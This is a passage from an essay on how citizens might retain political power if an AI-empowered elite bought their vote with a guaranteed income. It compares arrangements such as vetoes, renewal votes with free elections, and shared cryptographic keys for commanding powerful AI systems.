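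People also tend to reject bargains that their ancestors made from a position of weakness. O'Keefe cites colonial contracts that heavily favored foreign companies. After independence, the new governments saw renegotiating them as a legitimate part of decolonization. An AI device that nobody could change would prevent this kind of correction, which makes the lack of consent more serious.

### Giving back part of the vote

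Citizens and the elite could also agree on something between a fixed income and full democracy. The table compares several possibilities, assuming the elite respects the rules.

| Arrangement | What citizens could decide | What they still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of payment | Which of several listed payments to receive | Make any decision together |
| Veto over changes to the device | Whether to accept a change | Improve the deal without the elite's consent |
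| Elected arbitrator | Who interprets the promise | Deal with matters outside the contract |
| Regular renewal, with free elections if citizens refuse | Whether to continue the deal or take back the vote | Remove a ruler between renewals |
| Shared control of powerful AI systems | Whether the systems carry out certain orders | Give orders of their own |
| Vote on the tax alone | How much the elite pays | Choose who runs the army, courts and police |

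A veto would give citizens real power, but only to block changes. They could stop the elite from cutting a $10,000 payment, but they couldn't force an increase if rising rents made it inadequate. The drafters could avoid this problem by making the payment rise automatically unless citizens agreed otherwise.

Regular renewal votes would restore much more of citizens' power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends that governments' emergency AI systems expire automatically and that independent boards be able to revoke permission to use them. The elite's right to rule could similarly expire unless citizens renewed it. If refusing renewal stopped the payments, citizens with no other income might have to accept any terms. If refusal led to free elections, the elite would have to keep citizens satisfied, but it would also have a strong reason to cancel the renewal vote if it expected to lose.

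*The benevolence of the butcher* suggests giving everyone part of a cryptographic key needed to command powerful AI systems. If there were 100 million keyholders and an order needed the consent of 60 million, just over 40 million could block it by refusing. Seeking consent this way would be impractical for everyday decisions, but it could be required for orders to use force against civilians. Citizens would regain something like soldiers' power to refuse to fire, although they could not use it to choose a government or pass a law. The post does not work out how to build such a system.

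A vote on the tax alone would match democracy in the threat-of-revolution model, but in practice citizens would still have no say over most of what governments do.

Finally, citizens could keep the full vote and use a binding promise to guarantee a minimum income that elected governments could raise but not cut. Citizens would give up only the power to reduce their own payments, which would protect them if a later majority wanted to do so. But the elite would get no political power in return, so an elite that wanted to use binding promises to avoid democracy would have no reason to offer this.
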